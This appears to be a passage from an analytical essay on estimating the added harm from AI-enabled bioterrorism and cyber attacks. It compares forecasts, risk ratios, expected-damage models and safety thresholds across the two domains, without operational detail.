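The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the survey, reports a median risk estimate of 1.25% for that case. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the models had strong protections against misuse and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. The safeguards would therefore remove about 89% of the added risk, or 68% of the total risk.

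These figures are forecasts conditional on AI reaching expert level in virology, so they don't quite measure the effect of AI. A world with such AI may differ in other ways, such as having cheaper laboratory equipment, and the forecasters may have allowed for that. Most of them expected the condition to be met only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025.

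Their risk estimates should then have been near 1.5%, but a later survey by the institute again found a median of 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people around the time of the Active Site trial and asked about outbreaks that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The panel and the question were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the 0.3% median is a reason to doubt that people's answers about a hypothetical AI system predict what they will believe once it exists.

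Parry and colleagues also asked what their panel would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The panel's median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, a 2.3-fold increase, compared with the fivefold difference in the trial. This may be because most of the risk doesn't involve novices. The forecast included laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, and skilled people can cause both. If novices accounted for a third of the original risk, multiplying their part by five would multiply the total by 2.3.

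### From a trial result to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a model to connect a trial result to deaths. The model covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to cause an epidemic. It starts from a hypothetical trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them produce attack plans that experts judge satisfactory.

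The model divides potential attackers into biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. For each group, Righetti estimates how many people there are, how many could make the virus, how many would get caught and how many would try. The AI raises the share of graduates who could make the virus from about 1% to 11%. Righetti also assumes that the share who would try in a given year doubles, both among graduates (from 0.03 to 0.06 per million) and among the general public. Without that assumption, the estimate of added attacks by these two groups would be less than half as large, although the trial result would be the same.

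With AI, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates for the outcome with AI.

| Source and condition | Annual risk without and with AI | Difference* | Ratio* | Attributable fraction* |
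|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues: AI matches top virologists | 0.3%, 1.5% | 1.2 points | 5 | 0.80 |
| Same survey: half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 0.3%, 1.25% | 0.95 points | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| Same condition, with safeguards | 0.3%, 0.4% | 0.1 points | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Parry and colleagues: fivefold effect in a trial | 0.3%, 0.7% | 0.4 points | 2.3 | 0.57 |
| Righetti: author's estimate | 0.15%, 1.05% | 0.9 points | 7 | 0.86 |
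| Righetti: reviewers' medians | 0.1%, 0.6% | 0.5 points | 6 | 0.83 |

The columns with an asterisk are new calculations. In every estimate without safeguards, the risk would at least double. But the groups overlap in membership and share much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than five independent studies would give.

### SaferAI's cyber models

Analysts of cybercrime have more data, and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has used it to estimate all the parts of expected harm. For each of nine kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. They estimate these four quantities first for attackers with little or no useful AI, then for attackers with unrestricted access to the best models of late 2025.

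They define *efficacy uplift* as the ratio of the two success rates (the risk ratio) and *volume uplift* as the ratio of the total numbers of attempts. A third kind, *target uplift*, means that attackers can go after larger or better-defended victims. It has no simple formula.

Murray and colleagues divide an increase in harm among its factors using Shapley values on a logarithmic scale. If AI doubles the number of attempts, raises success 1.5-fold and raises damage 1.2-fold, harm rises 3.6-fold. The logarithms of 2, 1.5 and 1.2 add up to the logarithm of 3.6, so attempts account for 54% of the increase, success for 32% and damage for 14%. These shares don't depend on the order in which we change the factors, unlike the three-part split above.

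AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine models, but no single factor explained the increase in all seven. A trial that measured only success rates would therefore miss an important part of the increase for some kinds of attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because more attempts increase the risk of arrest.

Most of these estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Nine human specialists estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For that scenario, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but the models' estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. The specialists' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the models' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

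Expected harm fell in two of the risk models, those for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the language models estimated that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly an artifact of the method. The original estimates included a small chance of enormous damage, which raised the average. The language models often gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI, which removed much of that chance and lowered the average.

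### Cyber attacks and biology in the same units

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that destroy data, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. They asked a small panel of experts and forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful software exploits. Under that assumption, the panel's median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The panel answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at writing exploits than its predecessors. The panel's median forecasts that AI would reach this level in 2029 or 2031 now look too late.

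In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated the added harm across all cybercrime. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. Their inputs are assumptions they chose to illustrate the method.

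They did not produce a similar figure for biology because they thought there was too little evidence to estimate the number of attempts or the deaths per attack. They suggested a future threshold based on the ratio of success rates, such as a doubling. But Righetti's estimate allows a rough comparison.

| | Cyber attacks (Anterola and colleagues) | Epidemics caused by lone attackers (Righetti) |
|---|---|---|
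| Expected annual harm without AI | $500 billion | 2,000 deaths |
| Expected annual harm with AI | $568 billion | 14,000 deaths |
| Ratio | 1.14 | 7 |
| Attributable fraction | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Added harm | $68 billion | 12,000 deaths |
| Added harm at $5 million per death | $68 billion | $60 billion |
| Added harm at $10 million per death | $68 billion | $120 billion |
| Added harm at $20 million per death | $68 billion | $240 billion |

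The ratios, fractions and conversions are new calculations. Biology has by far the larger ratio, but the added harms are close enough that their ranking depends on the dollar value placed on a life. Biology adds more harm if that value is above about $5.7 million. With the reviewers' medians, which imply 6,000 added deaths, the threshold is about $11.3 million.

Some of the assumptions bias the comparison. Anterola and colleagues count none of the benefit that defenders get from AI. Nearly three-quarters of their added harm comes from phishing, email scams and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI halved that part, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Righetti leaves out states and larger groups. Both choices make cyber attacks look worse relative to biology. On the other hand, Righetti assumes no new safeguards, and the AI in that model is hypothetical.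 The comparison is too rough to say which domain is worse, but it shows that a ratio of 1.14 can't be dismissed just because the ratio in another domain is 7.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for a percentage threshold. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* discusses whether a 10% rise in cybercrime should count as a threshold. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, a 10% rise would add $50 billion in harm, but the interval for the baseline runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the added harm could be anywhere from $10 billion to $100 billion.

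Some domains don't fit on this scale. Anterola and colleagues don't estimate expected harm for AI that speeds up AI research, because it has no precedent and no single path to harm. Instead, they propose a threshold of five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months. By their calculation, Claude Mythos Preview reached 2.66 times Anthropic's earlier rate. That ratio compares speeds, so nobody can rank it against $68 billion or 12,000 deaths without first deciding what harm faster progress would do.

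### Rare disasters

In many domains a few extreme events do most of the damage, so the average depends on cases that may never have happened. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively, and they think slightly different versions could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. The two actual costs average $5.5 billion. If one worm in ten cost $100 billion and the rest averaged $5.5 billion, the overall average would be about $15 billion, so D would nearly triple because of a guess about something that hasn't happened.

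The same problem affects Righetti's figures for biology. The 2,000 deaths without AI and 14,000 with it are medians of many simulations, and the 90% range with AI runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. The average of such a lopsided distribution is well above its median. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve), a new approximate calculation gives averages of about 8,000 deaths without AI and 58,000 with it. The ratio is still about 7, but the added harm is 50,000 deaths instead of 12,000. The added harm would then be greater for biology than for cyber attacks if a life is valued at more than about $1.4 million.

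Even a correct average doesn't show how likely extreme losses are, which governments care about. A certain loss of $50 billion every year and a 1-in-200 yearly chance of losing $10 trillion have the same expected cost, but a country can plan for the first and might not recover from the second. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore proposes stating results as the probability that damage exceeds a given amount. In the invented pair, the pandemic attacks raise the yearly chance of a million deaths from about 0.2% to 1.0%, and fraud contributes nothing to it. This figure requires no exchange rate between money and lives, though someone still has to choose which amount of damage to use as the threshold.

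### Are the numbers too uncertain to use?

Critics of these risk models worry that multiplying several guesses produces a precise-looking answer that nobody has reason to believe. Defenders usually reply that a developer who releases an AI model has already made a judgement about the risk, and that explicit numbers let others find the step they disagree with. Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as order-of-magnitude guides, give wide intervals, and argue that this is still better than relying on intuition alone.

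SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* cites the US nuclear regulator's first probabilistic study of reactor accidents, published in 1975. The regulator partly rejected the findings four years later after heavy criticism. But the study had found that sequences of minor faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators had concentrated on, and such a sequence led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

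The comparison with nuclear power is more convincing for cyber attacks than for biology, because analysts can check some of their estimates of cyber risk against incident reports. As Anterola and colleagues point out, nobody has observed a sophisticated modern biological attack succeed from start to finish, so analysts have no outcomes to check their biological estimates against. Consulting more experts could improve the reasoning behind those estimates but couldn't show that they were right.

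A critic commenting on SaferAI's post objected that the model treats its factors as independent, even though the number of attacks may rise sharply if AI makes them very profitable, and defenders may spend more once losses grow. If doubling the success rate also tripled the number of attempts, harm would rise sixfold instead of twofold. The critic would rather ask experts directly about total damage, since they can take such reactions into account. If experts agree on every narrow question but still disagree about the total, the critic argued, the uncertainty is in how the organisers combined the answers.

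SaferAI's researchers accepted that fixed behaviour is probably the biggest weakness of their models, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that people asked about total damage may each imagine a different scenario. A direct estimate also doesn't show which factor is responsible, which a defender needs to know. They hope to use both methods and check one against the other. Halstead and Righetti have already done this for worms. Their direct estimates suggested a three- to fivefold increase in risk, and their step-by-step model estimated an additional $1 billion to $10 billion a year for the first major worm.

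### When nobody knows the baseline

Forecasters disagree about the baseline risk of a human-caused outbreak. In the later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the panel put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. If AI multiplied the risk by 5, it would add 0.02 percentage points to the lower estimate and 4 points to the higher one.

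Disagreement about the baseline is the best argument for reporting a ratio. Two analysts whose baselines differ 200-fold might still agree that AI would multiply the risk by about 5, and readers can apply that ratio to whatever baseline they believe. In Righetti's model, the ratio also stayed about the same whether it was calculated from medians or means, while the number of added deaths changed fourfold. But the ratio alone can't be used to rank biology against cyber attacks, because the added harm also depends on the unknown baseline.

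Analysts can often make progress by working out how high the baseline would have to be to change the decision. If B is the expected annual harm without AI and R is the ratio of expected harm with AI to expected harm without it, the added harm is B × (R − 1). Suppose R is 5, each outbreak kills 100,000 people and each death counts as $10 million, so an outbreak costs $1 trillion. The added harm then exceeds $1 billion a year if the annual chance of an outbreak without AI is above 0.025%, and exceeds the $67.9 billion estimated for cyber attacks if that chance is above 1.7%. The comparison depends as much on the number of deaths per outbreak as on this baseline chance. Most of the panel's estimates are below 1.7%, but if an outbreak would kill 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, the threshold drops to 0.07%, which is below the panel's median of 0.3%.

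The method fails when the baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant, which they assume nobody currently attempts. If AI made such attacks possible, every ratio would be undefined, and the added harm would be N1 × p1 × D1. Analysts would have to estimate how many people would try (N1), how often they would succeed (p1) and how much damage they would do (D1) without data from past attacks.
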